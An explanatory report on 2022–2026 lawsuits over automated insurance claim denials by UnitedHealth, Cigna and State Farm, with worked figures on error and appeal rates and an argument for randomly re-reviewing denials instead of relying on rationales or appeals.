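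In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over evidence about how it made decisions, which a clearer denial letter wouldn't provide. According to ArentFox Schiff, the order covers documents on the nH Predict tool, training materials, staff performance reviews and pay, the members of the company's AI review board, and contact details for the staff who took part in denying care to 300 patients. Some records go back to 2017, two years before the tool came into use. The judge wanted a baseline because a Senate investigation had found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for the type of care at issue more than doubled after it adopted the tool.

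The customers also claim a harm beyond wrong denials. In their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), they argue that they overpaid for their insurance, because they would not have paid as much had they known that nH Predict would replace the promised review. By that logic, even customers whose claims were correctly denied were harmed.

The original *Complaint* (2023) alleges that denial letters gave patients' Medicare eligibility as the sole reason for refusing cover. If nH Predict was the real cause, the letters misstated the reason. The court has made no finding on this.

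The complaint is also the source of a widely quoted "90% error rate". It alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If 0.2% of denials led to an appeal, the proven reversals were

0.90 × 0.002 = 0.0018

or 0.18% of all denials. The true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unchallenged denial was right, to nearly 100%, if every one was wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is a poor estimate for the rest.

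The case is still some way from trial. On 1 September 2026, the magistrate judge in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota moved the deadline for the customers' expert evidence to 14 October and let UnitedHealth amend its answer (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth had asked to add the defence that customers can't sue over prices filed with a regulator. As of October, no judge had certified the case as a class action, which would let the named customers represent everyone in the same position.

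### Cigna and PxDx

Cigna's PxDx system compares a claim with preset criteria and flags treatments that don't match. The customers allege that doctors then denied these claims in batches, without opening the files. They say that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That would be about 100 hours of review in total:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

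In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an algorithm. It had argued earlier that its doctors made the decisions, because they used the system to approve or deny claims. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. The judge held that a plan could not meet this promise by letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Judges assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so he has not found that Cigna's doctors behaved this way.

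The denial letters may have been fairly informative. A Cigna medical officer stated that Cigna sent a separate letter for every PxDx denial, listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy applied. The customers alleged that Cigna routinely hid its use of PxDx but offered no evidence, and the judge accepted that three of the customers had never been subject to PxDx review. The customers also alleged that Cigna had broken a California rule requiring true reasons for a denial. The judge didn't need to decide that point, because the allegation about missing medical review was enough for the state-law claim to proceed.

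Another customer, Randall Rentsch, received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but said he learned what the system did only in 2023, from a ProPublica article. The judge ruled that he had sued too late on his state-law claim, because the letter meant he could have discovered the problem earlier. His claim that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members survived because the time limit for that claim depended on what he actually knew. Naming a system in a letter can therefore help the insurer's defence without telling the customer anything useful.

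The customers' claim for unpaid benefits failed because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. One of them quoted Cigna's coverage policy, under which her ultrasound seemed medically necessary. But the judge treated this policy as Cigna's internal guidance, which doesn't always match the plan. A denial letter that cites only such guidance may lead a customer to quote the wrong document in court, so denial letters should also cite the plan clause.

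By August 2026, only two named customers remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the two sides were sharing witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut. On 30 October, the customers asked to represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Under the timetable both sides proposed, Cigna would respond in January 2027.

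### State Farm and unequal delays

In *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in Illinois in 2022, Black homeowners allege that State Farm's automated screening led to more paperwork and longer delays for them than for white homeowners. An explanation of a single decision could not reveal such a disparity. The plaintiffs relied partly on a survey of about 800 homeowners. In September 2023, the judge let one claim under the federal Fair Housing Act proceed and dismissed two others.

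### Which reasons need a faithful rationale

Most of the reasons that insurers give for explanations don't depend on faithfulness:

| Stated reason | Does it need a faithful rationale? | What would serve it better |
|---|---|---|
| Staff acceptance | No, a plausible one is enough | Links to the evidence, with tests of whether handlers catch errors |
| Consistent decisions | No | Deciding the same claims twice and comparing results |
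| Fewer complaints and appeals | No, but the letter must be sound and complete | Telling customers what is missing before they appeal |
| Customer trust | Partly, since an untrue reason can come to light | An easy way to contest the decision |
| Defence in disputes | Partly, for the same reason | A decision record and proof of real review |
| Audit | Yes, to find the cause of errors | Outcome testing, to find the errors in the first place |

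Staff acceptance is a risky goal by itself, because a system that staff like may also be one that they check too little.

A drop in appeals is just as ambiguous. Customers may appeal less because a better letter helped them understand a correct decision, or because the letter discouraged them. The UnitedHealth customers allege that the insurer relied on how few people appeal. An insurer that wants to use appeals as evidence should also check denials that nobody appealed.

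Outcome testing estimates how many denials are wrong, including those that customers never appeal. The insurer draws a random sample of denials and has experienced handlers decide them again without seeing the original result. If they find that 28 of 400 denials were wrong, the estimated error rate is 7%, and the true rate is probably between about 5% and 10%. If the insurer issues 50,000 denials a year, about 3,500 would be wrong at the estimated rate. With an appeal rate of 0.2%, only 100 customers would appeal, so appeals could reveal at most 100 of those errors.

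The test can also show what changed when a model arrived. Suppose an insurer used to deny 60 of every 1,000 claims, and 5% of those denials were wrong. With the model, it denies 120 of every 1,000, and 7% are wrong. The number of wrong denials per 1,000 claims is

before: 60 × 0.05 = 3

after: 120 × 0.07 = 8.4

The error rate among denials has barely changed, but nearly three times as many customers are wrongly denied payment. The higher denial rate alone wouldn't prove that wrongful denials had increased, because the insurer might have been paying too many claims before. Comparing results for different groups of customers could reveal the kind of pattern alleged against State Farm.

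The surviving legal claims against UnitedHealth and Cigna concern a promise about who makes coverage decisions, so good results wouldn't have protected the insurers from them. An insurer that promises review by a doctor has to provide it and keep evidence of it, or change the promise where the law allows.

Outcome testing also doesn't help the individual customer, who may be in the 7%. An easy appeal does, if someone new looks at the file. If 12% of the 50,000 customers appealed and each review cost 20, the insurer would spend 120,000 a year. But appeals depend on people who may be ill, old or unaware that they can object, so an insurer also needs the random sample.

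Once testing has found the errors, rationales can help an engineer trace the cause, but only if they are faithful. If all 28 wrong denials cite the same exclusion, for example, the engineer knows to start there.
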